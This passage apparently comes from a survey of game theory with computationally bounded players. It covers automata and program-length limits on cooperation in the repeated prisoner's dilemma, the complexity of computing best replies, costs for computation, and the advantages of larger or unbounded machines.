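*On Play by Means of Computing Machines* (Megiddo and Wigderson, 1986) extended the question from automata to Turing machines. Mor and Rosenschein describe the model as bounding the machine's number of states, which leaves the tape free for counting rounds. According to Chen and colleagues, the paper showed that such a bound can approximately sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, under a hypothesis they mention but do not state. The theorem is thus weaker than Neyman's for automata, which needs no unproved assumption.

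Cooperation might survive if the players' programs are filled with something else, as Neyman's passwords fill an automaton's states. The passwords themselves don't work here, because a program can copy a string received from the opponent onto its tape with one short routine, however long the string is, while an automaton needs many states to remember it. To use up code, the players need information that a program must contain from the start.

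Suppose a game lasts about a million rounds, its exact length has no short description, and programs are capped at 10,000 bits. In equilibrium, both players begin with the same fixed sequence of nearly 10,000 moves, chosen to have no pattern, so in each of these rounds they either both cooperate or both defect. They then cooperate until the end. Any departure from this plan triggers permanent defection.

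An honest program has to contain the opening, which takes up nearly all of its allowed length. To defect in the last round, a player also has to include the number of rounds, which takes about 20 more bits. The player can't make room for them by compressing the opening if the players have chosen one that is incompressible even in combination with T, as most strings are. Copying the opponent's moves doesn't help, because both players move at the same time. Leaving out part of the opening leads to a wrong move and immediate punishment.

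The opening includes about 5,000 rounds of mutual defection, in each of which a player earns 2 points less than under mutual cooperation. Over a million rounds, this lowers the average from 3 to about 2.99. Cooperation is approximate because the players use up their code during part of the game. The argument also holds only up to a constant. If T is a number like 2^20, naming it may take so little extra code that the result depends on details of the programming language.

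Chen and colleagues attribute a sharper condition to a 2005 paper by Lacôte: players can sustain cooperation in finitely repeated games if and only if the Kolmogorov complexity of one player's strategy is substantially smaller than the number of rounds. The construction above suggests why program length should be compared with the number of rounds. A move in the prisoner's dilemma is a choice between two actions, so it can reveal at most one bit of what a program contains. Using up L bits of code therefore takes at least about L rounds. This leaves at most about T − L rounds for cooperation, which is 99 percent of the game when L is 1 percent of T and none of it when L is as large as T.

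The other direction is easiest to see when each player chooses a single program. If both caps exceed T by a modest constant, a program can list any sequence of T moves, and cooperation unravels as it does for automata with T states. Lacôte's condition involves only one player's strategy, which fits the earlier example where capping one automaton was enough to stop backward induction.

This condition resembles the one for automata if we measure memory in bits. A program with b bits of memory can be in 2^b different states, so a cap of m states is a cap of log₂ m bits. Neyman's original theorem allows up to T^k states, or k × log₂ T bits. For a million rounds and k = 10, that is about 200 bits, or 25 bytes. In Neyman's later theorem, the number of bits of memory must become negligible compared with the number of rounds, and in Lacôte's condition the same is true of the number of bits of code.

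The survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* credits Papadimitriou and Yannakakis with showing that cooperation between automata in a T-round game ends once both players may use 2^(T − 1) states. Storing that many states takes only T − 1 bits of memory, which for a 100-round game is 99 bits, or less than 13 bytes. A program with one kilobyte of working memory reaches the threshold in any game of up to 8,193 rounds. The limits in the automaton theorems are therefore far too tight to describe the memory of real software in games of ordinary length.

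### Charging for length

The rules can also penalize players for complexity instead of capping it. In *On Kolmogorov Complexity and the Costs of Carrying out Strategies*, Smith (2000) proposes a Kolmogorov-style measure for this purpose and applies it to finitely repeated two-player games. The measure includes many other complexity measures as special cases.

Programs can count rounds with very little code, so a penalty on code length is much less effective than a penalty on states. Defecting in the last round gains 2 points. In a game of a million rounds, an automaton needs nearly a million extra states to do this, so a penalty of about two millionths of a point per state is enough to deter it. A program needs only about 20 extra bits, so the penalty has to be about a tenth of a point per bit. Lengthening the game to a trillion rounds only lowers the required penalty to about 0.05 points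 per bit.

Rubinstein's objection to unused states also applies to code, since a player who uses grim can shorten the program by a few bits by deleting the punishment. If a cooperating pair of programs is to be stable when length lowers a player's payoff, the programs must run their punishing instructions in ordinary play, as the machines with Showoff states do.

*Game Theory with Costly Computation* uses discounting to sustain cooperation even when the penalty for keeping a counter is small. In its example, any machine that keeps a memory loses at least a fixed amount α, whether it stores one bit or a thousand, and a point earned in round m counts for only δ^m, with δ between 0.5 and 1. Defecting in the last of N rounds then gains a player 2δ^N, and the penalty deters it if α is at least that large. With δ = 0.99 and 1,000 rounds, the last round is worth so little that defecting gains less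 than a ten-thousandth of a point, so a very small penalty is enough to sustain cooperation.

### Unpredictable strategies without randomising

In the prisoner's dilemma, complexity matters because players can't describe a profitable deviation within their complexity limits. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, complexity can help a player directly by making its moves hard to predict. Players of matching pennies normally need to toss coins to be unpredictable. Hu asks whether fixed strategies can also be unpredictable in an infinitely repeated game if each player is limited in what it can compute.

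In Hu's model, each player has a set of computable functions and can use any strategy in that set. The players observe each other's past moves in one version of the model and commit to a whole sequence of moves in advance in the other. Luce and Raiffa give an example of advance commitment in which two air commanders assign actions to their pilots for many identical fights.

If both players can compute the same functions, there is no equilibrium when they observe past moves, because whatever strategy either player uses, the other can compute its next move and win every round. Giving one player strictly more computing power doesn't create an equilibrium in the version with fixed sequences. If the stronger player wins when the coins match, then in equilibrium it would have to win nearly every round, even if the opponent switched to all heads or to all tails. Its sequence would then have to be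 almost all heads and also almost all tails.

An equilibrium therefore requires each player to be able to compute something that the other can't. Hu's sufficient condition, mutual complexity, is that each player can compute a sequence that is complex relative to the other's abilities. This means that any method of description available to the opponent can shorten the first T terms by at most b bits, where b may depend on the method but not on T.

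This protects a player because a predictable sequence can be compressed. If the opponent could guess 60 percent of the moves in matching pennies, its prediction program and a record of its wrong guesses would together describe the whole sequence. The record takes about 0.971 bits per round, so a million moves would need about 971,000 bits instead of a million. The saving of 29,000 bits would grow with the number of rounds and eventually exceed any constant b. Hu proves that under mutual complexity, every mixed equilibrium of the single-round game has a corresponding equilibrium of the repeated game in which nobody randomises.

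The theorem depends on long-run average payoffs. Hu shows that if players discount the future, the version with observed moves has no equilibrium when the single-round game has no pure-strategy equilibrium. Any finite list is computable, so a player can always write the right replies for the first thousand rounds into its strategy, and those rounds may account for most of the discounted payoff.

Hu applies the result to studies of tennis serves and penalty kicks, which test whether players' choices look random. A server who alternates between left and right is not playing an equilibrium strategy, since the opponent can predict the pattern. But Hu finds equilibrium strategies for matching pennies in which heads outnumber tails at every point in the sequence. A tester could notice this regularity, but the opponent cannot use it to raise its long-run average payoff. A player can therefore fail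 a test for randomness and still be in equilibrium.

The model requires more than ordinary software can do. Each player's set includes everything that a Turing machine can compute, so no ordinary program could produce a sequence that is complex relative to the opponent, even with unlimited time. An actual program would have to get the sequence from outside, for example from a physical source of random bits.

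### Length, memory and running time

A strategy with a small memory can still need a long program. Chen and colleagues define a strategy with N bits of memory by a rule that takes those bits and the opponent's last move, and returns new bits and an action. Written out as a table, the rule has 2^(N + 1) rows with N + 1 bits of output in each. With ten bits of memory, the table has 22,528 bits of output, and a shorter program can compute the rule only if the rule has some regularity. Their measure of size therefore includes both the memory and the description of the rule.

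They also point out that programs can get around limits on memory. If a program can read the full history before each move, it can store the intermediate results of a calculation in its own past moves, as a string of cooperations and defections. This lets a program with very little working memory carry out computations that would normally need much more. Chen and colleagues prevent this by showing the program only the opponent's last move.

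A limit on memory also limits how long a program can run before halting, because a program with b bits of memory and no new input has only 2^b possible configurations, and if it returns to one of them it repeats itself forever. A limit on code length sets no practical limit on running time. Among the Turing machines with five states and two symbols that halt on a blank tape, the longest-running takes 47,176,870 steps, and its instructions fit in 46 bits. With six states, some machines halt only after more steps than any physical computer could carry out.

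A player with a short program may therefore have enormous computing power. In a 100-round game, a few lines of code can try all 2^100 sequences of moves against a known opponent and pick the best. This would take about 40 trillion years at a billion sequences a second, but a rule that limits only length allows it. For this reason, Chen and colleagues consider unlimited time and storage unrealistic and instead study programs with limits on both.

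## Finding and computing a best reply to a program

In an equilibrium, each player's program is a best reply to the other's. Finding a best reply can be easy, too slow to be practical, or impossible, depending on how powerful the opponent's program is.

### Replying to an automaton

Each move a player makes against an automaton earns a payoff and determines the automaton's next state. A player who knows the automaton can therefore find a best reply by looking for the reachable cycle of states with the highest average payoff. Tit for tat has two states, which allow three cycles. Steady cooperation earns 3 a round, alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5 and 0 for an average of 2.5, and steady defection earns 1, so the best reply is to cooperate. Against an automaton with a million states, the player has only two million moves to consider, which an ordinary computer can handle.

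Every automaton has a best reply that is also an automaton, but Nachbar and Zame (1996) point out in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* that there may be no automaton that can find it. A theory in which the players are automata therefore relies on a more powerful machine to choose their strategies, and a Turing machine can always do this.

The search takes much longer if the player has to identify the opponent's machine by playing against it. In *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, Fortnow and Whang describe an automaton with n states that defects until the player makes a particular sequence of n − 1 moves. After that, it cooperates as long as the player defects. A player who knows the sequence soon earns 5 in every round, but one who doesn't may have to try nearly all 2^(n − 1) possibilities, earning at most 1 a round in the meantime.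 With 31 states, this can take more than a billion rounds.

Experimenting can also do permanent damage. If the opponent is using grim, a player who defects once to find out loses the chance to cooperate with it. In matching pennies, a player who predicts the opponent's move wins the round whatever the move is, so the opponent cannot punish earlier experiments. Fortnow and Whang give a strategy for this game that learns to beat any deterministic automaton in a number of rounds polynomial in n.

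There may be no best reply to an automaton that tosses coins, even in matching pennies. Against one of Fortnow and Whang's examples, a player who shows tails for k rounds and heads from then on expects a long-run average of 1 − 2^(−k). Showing tails for one more round always halves the gap between this average and 1, but a player who shows tails forever loses every round.

*Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) shows that a strategy with a fixed amount of memory, even one that randomises, has a best reply with a fixed amount of memory. If the opponent is drawn at random from several such strategies, as in a tournament, the best reply is in general hard to compute and may need infinite memory.

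### Programs with no computable best reply

In a game of fixed length, trying every sequence of moves will find the best reply to any program that always answers. This doesn't work in a game that never ends. Knoblauch (1994), in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed that some programs in such a game have no computable best reply when players care about their long-run average payoff. Nachbar and Zame proved the same for a large class of games with discounted payoffs, including the prisoner's dilemma.

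Some programs have no best reply, computable or not. For example, a program can give the player a higher long-run average payoff for each round the player waits, but give nothing until the player stops waiting. Any player who stops would have done better to stop later, and a player who never stops gets nothing.

Other programs have a best reply that no program can carry out. Fortnow and Whang construct such an opponent from a numbered list of all possible programs. The opponent schedules infinitely many test rounds for each program on the list and divides the game into phases, each about as long as all the earlier phases together.

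Each phase checks one program, one of its test rounds and one running time, for example program 17, its fourth test round and 2,000 steps. The opponent runs program 17 on the history before that test round. If the program outputs a move after exactly 2,000 steps, and the player made the same move in that round, the opponent defects for the whole phase. Otherwise it cooperates throughout.

Now suppose the player uses program 17. In each of its test rounds the program takes some number of steps, and a later phase checks exactly that number. The player is therefore punished in infinitely many phases. It earns at most 1 a round in such a phase and at most 5 a round before it, so its average is at most 3 by the end of the phase. Since every program has a number on the list, no program can keep its average above 3.

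A player who was not limited to programs could average 5. In each test round, this player would make the opposite of the tested program's move, and in all other rounds it would defect. The opponent would then always cooperate, and the test rounds are too rare to affect the average. But the player would have to know whether each tested program ever answers. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. The opponent avoids this problem by running each program for only a fixed number of steps. It can even run in polynomial time, meaning its steps per round grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of rounds played.

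A game's payoffs determine whether it allows such opponents. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, give simple conditions that determine the answer for any two-player game with long-run average payoffs. Matching pennies allows none, since computing the opponent's next move is enough to win.

The problem is less serious if players discount the future, because a program can list the best moves for the early rounds, which matter most. With a discount factor of 0.99, all rounds after the first 1,000 together make up less than 0.005 percent of the total weight. Finding the list by brute force would still be impractically slow.

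### Opponents with limited time or memory

Chen and colleagues ask whether there is a faster way to find the best reply when the game has a fixed number of rounds and the opponent's program runs in polynomial time. They prove that the problem is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

Their proof builds an opponent from a logic puzzle. Suppose the puzzle is to make "x or y", "z or not x", and "not y or not z" all true. The opponent treats the player's first three moves as the values of x, y and z, with cooperation meaning true and defection meaning false. It cooperates for the rest of the game if those moves solve the puzzle, and defects otherwise. The player can get it to cooperate by cooperating, defecting and then cooperating again.

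A puzzle with 300 variables has about 2 × 10^90 possible openings. The opponent can check any one of them almost instantly, but no known method quickly solves every puzzle of this kind. In a game of 10,000 rounds, a player who solves the puzzle can earn 5 points in each of the last 9,700 rounds, while a player who fails earns at most 1 per round, a difference of at least 38,800 points. A fast general method for finding best replies would solve all such puzzles, which would prove that P = NP. Most computer scientists think that P ≠ NP, though nobody has proved it.

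The hard part is finding the best reply, since a program can simply list the moves once they are known. The theorem is also about the worst case. The best replies to grim and tit for tat are easy to find, and players can build equilibria from programs like these.

A best reply can also be hard to compute against opponents that aren't designed around puzzles. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) considers an opponent that uses a standard learning algorithm, which gives more weight to actions that have done well so far. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time player can compute a near-best strategy against it in general. The proof uses base games much larger than the prisoner's dilemma.

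If the opponent has limited memory instead, Chen and colleagues prove that finding the best reply is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. The opponent in their model sees only the player's last move, so route planning still works in principle. But with 100 bits of memory, the map can have about 10^30 places.

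In the proof, the opponent's memory stores the current configuration of a computation that can branch at each step, and the player's moves choose the branches. The opponent defects until the computation reaches an accepting state and cooperates from then on. The shortest sequence of moves that reaches such a state may be far too long to write down.

The best reply may also have to be larger than the program it replies to. Under a standard conjecture about memory, Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed multiple of the opponent's size (plus a small allowance for the number of rounds) is always enough. By contrast, a best reply to an automaton in the infinitely repeated game never needs more states than the automaton has. A reply to an N-bit program needs only N bits to track the opponent's state and a few more to count rounds, and the extra size is for working out or storing which move to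 make.

These limits also create new equilibria if both players know about them. Suppose that in an infinitely repeated game, one player's program lets the other player's first move determine how it plays. If the other player cooperates, the program plays grim from then on. If the other player defects, the program sets an exam by asking questions in certain rounds and treating the other player's moves as answers. It checks the answers later, cooperates as long as they are all correct, and defects forever after a mistake.

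A player who can answer every question averages 5 a round by taking the exam and defecting in the other rounds. Chen and colleagues show how to choose questions that no program within a given time limit can keep answering correctly, although a program with a somewhat higher limit can. Players with the lower limit earn more by avoiding the exam and cooperating, which gives them 3 a round. This is an equilibrium between them, but raising their limit would eliminate it, even though a higher limit takes no strategies away.

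### Charging for computation

Another approach is to let players compute as much as they like but penalize them for it. Rubinstein penalized players for the number of states in their automata. In Halpern and Pass's *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), the players choose Turing machines, and the penalty can depend on both the machine and its input, because the same program may run much longer on some inputs than on others.

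Suppose a player receives a large random number and has to say whether it is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing earns $1. The player should work out the answer if computation is free, but pass if computing it costs more than the extra dollar.

Penalising randomness can leave a game with no equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors without penalties, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability one third. Suppose a program that randomises receives a slightly larger penalty than one that doesn't. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed action does at least as well as randomising before penalties, so the player does better overall by using that action. Neither player can therefore randomise in equilibrium. But if both players use fixed actions, at least one could do better by switching, so there is no equilibrium.

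The same thing happens if only the steps after the first 10,000 reduce a player's payoff. A program that tosses at most T fair coins can produce only probabilities that are whole multiples of 1/2^T, and one third isn't one of them. The players can still come extremely close to equal probabilities, so an approximate equilibrium exists.

A finite game still has an equilibrium if a mixture costs only the average cost of the programs in it. The costs then only change the payoffs of an ordinary finite game, so Nash's theorem applies. Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai use this kind of cost in an example from *An Approach to Bounded Rationality*, in which two players buy chess programs for a $100,000 match. Program A costs $10,000 and program B costs $50,000. The table gives White's chance of winning.

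| | Black buys A | Black buys B |
|---|---|---|
| White buys A | 55% | 13% |
| White buys B | 93% | 51% |

Upgrading to B raises White's chance of winning by 38 percentage points. That is worth $38,000, less than the extra $40,000 it costs. The upgrade is worth $42,000 to Black. So White buys A, Black buys B, and Black wins 87 percent of the time, even though White has the advantage whenever both use the same program.

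Halpern and Pass acknowledge that their model penalizes players for the computation used to run a machine but not for working out which machine is best. This omission is serious given the results on logic puzzles, where the best reply takes little computation to run but a lot to find. Halpern and Pass suggest that the model fits players who already have enough experience to know how the machines perform.

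### The factoring game

Ben-Sasson and colleagues also describe a game in which Alice sends Bob a number and Bob wins if he can find its prime factors. In standard game theory Bob always wins, because players can do unlimited computation. In practice, Alice should win by sending a large random number, provided that factoring is as hard as most experts believe.

Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, resolve this by discounting each player's payoff for the time its program takes. Before discounting, the winner gets 2 and the loser 1. Each step of Alice's program reduces her payoff by a fraction ε, and each step of Bob's reduces his by a smaller fraction, ε^c. Fortnow and Santhanam look for pairs of programs where neither player can gain by switching as ε approaches zero, which represents computing time mattering less and less.

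Bob wins in every equilibrium if factoring is easy on average, but if it is hard on average, there is an equilibrium in which Alice sends a random number and Bob gives up immediately. If ε is one millionth, the number has about 50,000 bits, and at one step per bit, Alice loses about 5 percent of her payoff by writing it. If c is 2, Bob loses a trillionth of his payoff per step. Giving up earns him 1, so factoring the number is worthwhile only if he can do it in fewer than about 700 billion steps.

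Even when factoring is hard, there is another equilibrium in which Bob wins. Bob uses a program that will factor any number, however long it takes, and Alice sends the number 2. Alice can't gain by sending a harder number, because Bob's program would eventually factor it and the time it takes doesn't reduce her payoff. But Bob would lose almost his entire payoff if he carried out this threat. Fortnow and Santhanam argue that Alice, who moves first, can choose the equilibrium she prefers.

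Alice's advantage also depends on which programs Bob can switch to. If he can tailor his program to the value of ε, he can use one that contains a table of all the numbers Alice might send and their factors. Looking up an answer is fast, so Bob wins even if factoring is hard. For 50,000-bit numbers, the table could need about 2^50,000 entries, but a penalty on running time alone doesn't rule it out, because that penalty doesn't depend on the program's length.

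### Discounted time when programs read code

Fortnow had earlier applied discounting to programs that read each other's code. Such a program can punish its opponent without searching for a punishment. It runs the opponent's program, sees which action it chooses, and plays the action that gives the opponent the lowest payoff.

In his equilibrium, each program checks whether the other has the expected text. If the texts match, both play the agreed actions. Otherwise, the program simulates the other and punishes it. A deviating program that never outputs an action gets nothing. One that does output an action has in effect moved first, so it gets at most 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and loses every time in matching pennies, instead of averaging 0.

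The programs can also coordinate on a random outcome. Suppose the players want a fair coin to decide who exploits whom, so that each has an expected payoff of 2.5. Each player puts a randomly chosen bit into its program, and the programs read both bits. If the bits match, the first player cooperates and the second defects. If they differ, the roles reverse. Neither player can bias the result through its choice of bit, because the other's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

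Fortnow proves that programs like these can get arbitrarily close to any average payoffs that are at least as high as what a deviator would get, provided the discount is small enough. Each player must also have some outcome strictly better than being punished. Otherwise, a player might gain nothing from reading the other program and would save time by acting immediately.

### When time-limited players have no equilibrium

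A looser limit on computing time can leave a game without any equilibrium. *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (Halpern, Pass and Reichman, 2018) describes a game in which two players get a series of increasingly difficult puzzles, and the player who solves more of them wins. The puzzles use a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. In a game of size n, solving puzzle i by brute force takes roughly n^i steps. If n is 1,000, the first three puzzles take about a thousand, a million and a billion steps.

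The players may use any polynomial-time program. Each such program has a running time below some fixed power of n, so it can reliably solve only a limited number of puzzles when n is large. A program whose running time is bounded by a higher power of n is also allowed, and it can solve more. Since a better program is always available, the game has no equilibrium, not even an approximate one, provided that sufficiently strong one-way functions exist. Halpern, Pass and Reichman compare this to Bitcoin mining, where miners keep buying more powerful hardware to solve puzzles.

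The arms race depends on players being able to compute for longer without lowering their payoffs. Fortnow and Santhanam show that if payoffs are discounted for computing time, every game with bounded, computable payoffs has an equilibrium in their sense, even if the players have infinitely many actions, as long as the actions can be listed. In the game where the larger integer wins, for example, both players take so long to write down huge numbers that their payoffs shrink to zero.

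A fixed limit on the number of steps doesn't guarantee an equilibrium either. In another example from Halpern, Pass and Reichman, two programs play matching pennies and then use their remaining steps to print characters. The one that prints more gets a bonus of 1. Tossing a coin takes at least one step, so a player always does better to write a fixed choice into the program and use the saved step to print another character. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in fixed choices, so this game has no equilibrium.

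This is consistent with Nash's theorem, even though a cap on steps and program size leaves only finitely many programs. The theorem assumes that randomising uses no computation. That holds if a player can toss a coin before submitting a program, but the theorem doesn't apply here because the program has to toss the coin itself, which uses up some of its steps.

Limits on computation can also make equilibria easier to find. Earlier work by Borgs and colleagues suggested that finding even an approximate equilibrium is intractable in infinitely repeated games with three or more players. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) shows that finding one takes only polynomial time if the players are polynomial-time programs with memory and secure public-key encryption exists.

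With three players, the problem is how two of them can punish the third effectively. Suppose all three choose heads or tails, and the third player loses if the two punishers choose the same side and the third chooses the opposite one. If the punishers toss separate coins, the third player loses a quarter of the time. If they can secretly share the result of one toss, the third player loses half the time. But all their moves are public, so a player with unlimited computing power could work out any secret they tried to share.

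In the solution, everyone starts by playing an agreed sequence of moves. If someone deviates, the others use their moves to exchange encrypted messages and agree on a secret random number. They use this number to generate coordinated punishments that look random to the deviator. A polynomial-time deviator can't break the encryption in time to predict the punishments.

Both results allow the players any polynomial amount of computing time. Extra computation always earns a higher payoff in the puzzle game, but in the repeated game it helps only if it finds the punishers' secret, which a polynomial-time player has almost no chance of doing.

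## When one player's program is larger than the other's

If size is a form of capability, a player with a larger program should be able to beat a player with a smaller one. Repeated matching pennies is a good test of this, because a player who can predict the opponent wins every round. Suppose the winner of each round gains 1 point, the loser loses 1, and the players care about their long-run averages. Each player submits an automaton. One player's automaton can have at most n states and the other's at most m, where m is larger than n. The players may pick their automata at random, but the automata are deterministic. The larger machine averages 1 if it predicts perfectly, while both players average 0 if neither can predict the other.

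The player with the smaller program has to choose that program at random to have any protection, because a best reply to a fixed n-state machine never needs more than n states. In matching pennies, that reply wins every round.

Li and Deng (2025) show in *Will AI Trade?* that the game has no equilibrium if neither player randomises, whatever the players' maximum periods are. Each player commits in advance to a sequence of moves that eventually repeats, with a period no longer than that player's maximum. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, some player can always gain at least 1/3 by switching sequences. The player with the longer maximum period could switch to a sequence of the same length as its opponent's that wins every round, so it gains at least 1/3 unless it already averages more than 2/3. If it does, the opponent averages less than 1/3 and could get more than 2/3 by reversing all its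 moves.

Li and Deng interpret the lack of equilibrium as a reason for AI agents to keep trading with each other. Their model seems to give little support for this, since players choose one sequence at the start and never revise it.

### Hiding behind a random cycle

In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1991) asked how large a machine has to be to profit from an opponent's limits when both players can randomise. The main theorem is that the larger machine's advantage vanishes in the limit if its size m grows more slowly than exponentially in the smaller machine's size n, meaning that log m divided by n tends to zero. This includes m = n² and even m = n^10.

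As a defence, the smaller player tosses a coin n times before the game and builds a machine that plays the n results over and over, ignoring the opponent. The opponent may know the player is doing this, but doesn't know how the tosses came out.

An automaton that remembers one full cycle can predict every later move. But to remember n coin tosses, it needs a different state for each of the 2^n possible results, so an automaton with far fewer states can't store most of the cycle.

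The larger machine could still do well by luck. It starts each cycle in one of its m states. From a given state, its moves depend only on the earlier tosses in that cycle, so each move has a 50 percent chance of correctly predicting the next toss. Some states will happen to do well against a particular cycle, and the machine might keep returning to one of them. The smaller player is safe if m is too small for any state to do much better than chance. The table shows the odds for a cycle of 100 moves.

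| Correct guesses out of 100 | Larger player's average payoff | Chance for a given state | States needed before one such state is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 60 | 0.2 or more | 2.8% | about 35 |
| at least 75 | 0.5 or more | 1 in 3.5 million | about 3.5 million |
| at least 90 | 0.8 or more | 1 in 6.5 × 10^16 | about 6.5 × 10^16 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 in 1.3 × 10^30 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

With 100 states the protection is imperfect, because a modest opponent can expect to guess 60 percent of the moves. With 1,000 states, the chance that a given state of the opponent guesses at least 60 percent is about 1 in 7 billion, so even an opponent with a million states has less than 1 chance in 7,000 of having such a state. This chance per state falls exponentially as n grows, and an opponent can't compensate if its number of states grows more slowly than the chance falls.

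Neyman adds that a player whose machine is much larger than the opponent's doesn't need to randomise. For a random cycle of 3,000 moves, the chance that some ten-state machine can guess 60 percent of the moves is less than 1 in 1,000. A player with 3,000 states can therefore choose one of the many cycles that no ten-state machine can guess this well, and can even announce it in advance, because an opponent limited to ten states can't make much use of the information.

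### How many states it takes to predict an opponent

A large enough machine can always win. Ben-Porath describes one that identifies its opponent from the opponent's moves, then switches to a part of its own state graph designed to beat that opponent. It needs n states for each possible n-state opponent, or about 10^24 states in total for n = 10.

Neyman's survey gives a much smaller machine, with about K × n² × |A|^n states, where |A| is the number of actions available to the opponent and K is a constant that sets the chance of failure. The machine tries patterns until one works, without identifying the opponent.

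The machine consists of many blocks of n states. Each block contains a random guess at the opponent's next n moves, and the machine plays the winning reply to each guess. After a wrong guess it goes on to the next block. In matching pennies, all n guesses in a block are right with probability 1/2^n. When they are, the opponent must have repeated a state, because it has only n states and has passed through n + 1 positions. If the machine then returns to the right point in its own block, both machines will repeat the same moves forever. The return point is also random, and is right with probability at least 1/n.

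Each block thus has at least a 1 in n × 2^n chance of locking on to the opponent. With 5n × 2^n blocks, the machine fails less than 1 percent of the time.

| States of the smaller machine | States of the larger machine | Memory for that many states | Rounds the search may take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512,000 | 19 bits | about 5 million |
| 100 | 6 × 10^34 | 116 bits | about 6 × 10^36 |

Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, show that the larger player gains its advantage gradually rather than all at once at 2^n states. With 2.001^n states, its average payoff in matching pennies approaches 1 as n grows. With 1.999^n states, the average stays below 1 but quite close to it. Their machine accepts a block even if a few of the guesses are wrong. Allowing at most one error in 100 moves, for example, makes 101 strings acceptable instead of one and lowers the average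 payoff by only 0.02 points a round.

For smaller m, the random cycle limits the larger player's payoff, but Neyman and Spencer left open exactly how large that payoff can be. Neyman conjectures that it changes continuously with the ratio of log m to n, except for at most one jump.

### Memory and time

The exponential threshold is less demanding when measured in memory, because n bits are enough to record which of 2^n states a machine is in. The memory needed grows linearly with the number of states in the opponent's machine, so a machine whose state fits in 15 bytes can beat an opponent with 100 states.

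This comparison slightly favors the larger machine, because the 100-state opponent needs only 7 bits to store its state. The gap between the two is still exponential when measured in bits of working memory. But a program that plays a random cycle of n moves must also contain the cycle, which takes about n bits of code. If we count code as well as working memory, a program can record the cycle with about as much storage as its opponent uses to hold it.

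Time is a bigger obstacle for the guessing machine. At a billion rounds a second, the search against a 100-state opponent could take 2 × 10^20 years. Long-run averages don't reflect this delay, because no finite number of rounds affects them.

A player with unlimited memory can learn much faster. It can consider every n-state machine, discard those that don't fit the opponent's moves so far, and predict whatever most of the remaining machines would play next. Every wrong prediction eliminates at least half of them. Since there are about 10^23 ten-state machines, the player loses at most 76 rounds, however long the game lasts. Against a 100-state machine it loses at most 1,428.

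These figures grow roughly in proportion to n log n. Neyman and Spencer cite a matching result that an unlimited player gets nearly the full benefit of prediction in any game with far more than n log n rounds. Neyman conjectures that the advantage disappears if the game is much shorter than that.

Fortnow and Whang's learning strategy for matching pennies takes only polynomial time, without going through 10^23 machines before every move, which would be impractical. The exponential threshold therefore protects a small automaton from other automata, but offers little protection from an ordinary computer program, which can keep a record of the game and use it to work out what the opponent is doing.

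### Limited recall

Lehrer proved a similar theorem in 1988 for players who remember only the most recent rounds. According to Ben-Porath, a player who remembers more rounds than the other has no advantage in the limit if the length of the longer memory grows more slowly than exponentially in the length of the shorter one.

The defence is again a random cycle, but the cycle can now be far longer than the player's memory. In Neyman's version of the proof, the player finds its place in the cycle by looking at its own last n moves, which works if no stretch of n moves occurs twice. For a random cycle of a million moves and a recall of 60 rounds, the chance of a repeat is less than 1 in 2 million. An opponent who remembers 1,000 rounds can't store enough of the cycle to guess 53 percent of its moves correctly. But the player needs a long program, because the rule for continuing the cycle contains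 about a million bits.

In a game shorter than the cycle, even perfect memory doesn't help the opponent, because every move is a new coin toss. Neyman shows more generally that a player who recalls n rounds is safe from an unlimited opponent if the length of the game is below some exponential function of n. *The strategic value of recall* (Peretz, 2012) gives an explicit formula for what each side can achieve in the limit, based on the single-round game, the number of rounds and the players' recall.

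### When it pays to be predictable

In games that are not zero-sum, size matters partly because it affects how severely players can punish each other. Ben-Porath shows that if the larger machine stays below the exponential threshold, two players have the same equilibrium payoffs in the limit as in the ordinary folk theorem. Above the threshold, the larger player can predict the smaller one's moves and use those predictions to punish it, so the smaller player's threat point may fall. The threat point does not fall in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who always defects gets at least 1 a round even if the opponent predicts every move.

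The limited player may even have the advantage. Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, studied a player who must use a finite automaton against an opponent with no limits. They proved that the unlimited player has a dominant strategy, a best reply to every possible automaton. In essence, the unlimited player experiments until it can predict the automaton well enough, then plays the best reply. Experimenting does not lower its long-run average payoff.

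The theorem applies only to connected automata, in which every state can be reached from every other. This excludes machines like grim, which could punish the unlimited player forever for one experiment. Fortnow and Whang extend a weaker version of the result to all automata. They let the unlimited player experiment during a grace period, and its strategy only has to be optimal given what happened during that period.

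Gilboa and Samet call the result "the tyranny of the weak", because the limited player can sometimes use the dominant strategy to blackmail its opponent. A four-state machine shows how this could work in the prisoner's dilemma. The machine defects in its first three states and cooperates in the fourth. It advances from a defecting state only if the opponent cooperates, and otherwise returns to the first state. After cooperating, it starts over.

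An opponent who always defects never gets past the first state and earns 1 a round. The best reply is to cooperate three times and then defect, which earns 0, 0, 0 and 5, for an average of 1.25. The limited player earns 5, 5, 5 and 0, for an average of 3.75. This is more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, and three times what the unlimited player gets.

The unlimited player could refuse to cooperate, but it would lose a quarter of a point per round and wouldn't change the machine. The limited player benefits because it can't abandon its strategy. In matching pennies the same inability hurts it badly, and Gilboa and Samet show that in any repeated zero-sum game the unlimited player can hold every finite automaton down to the payoff it would get if its moves were known in advance.

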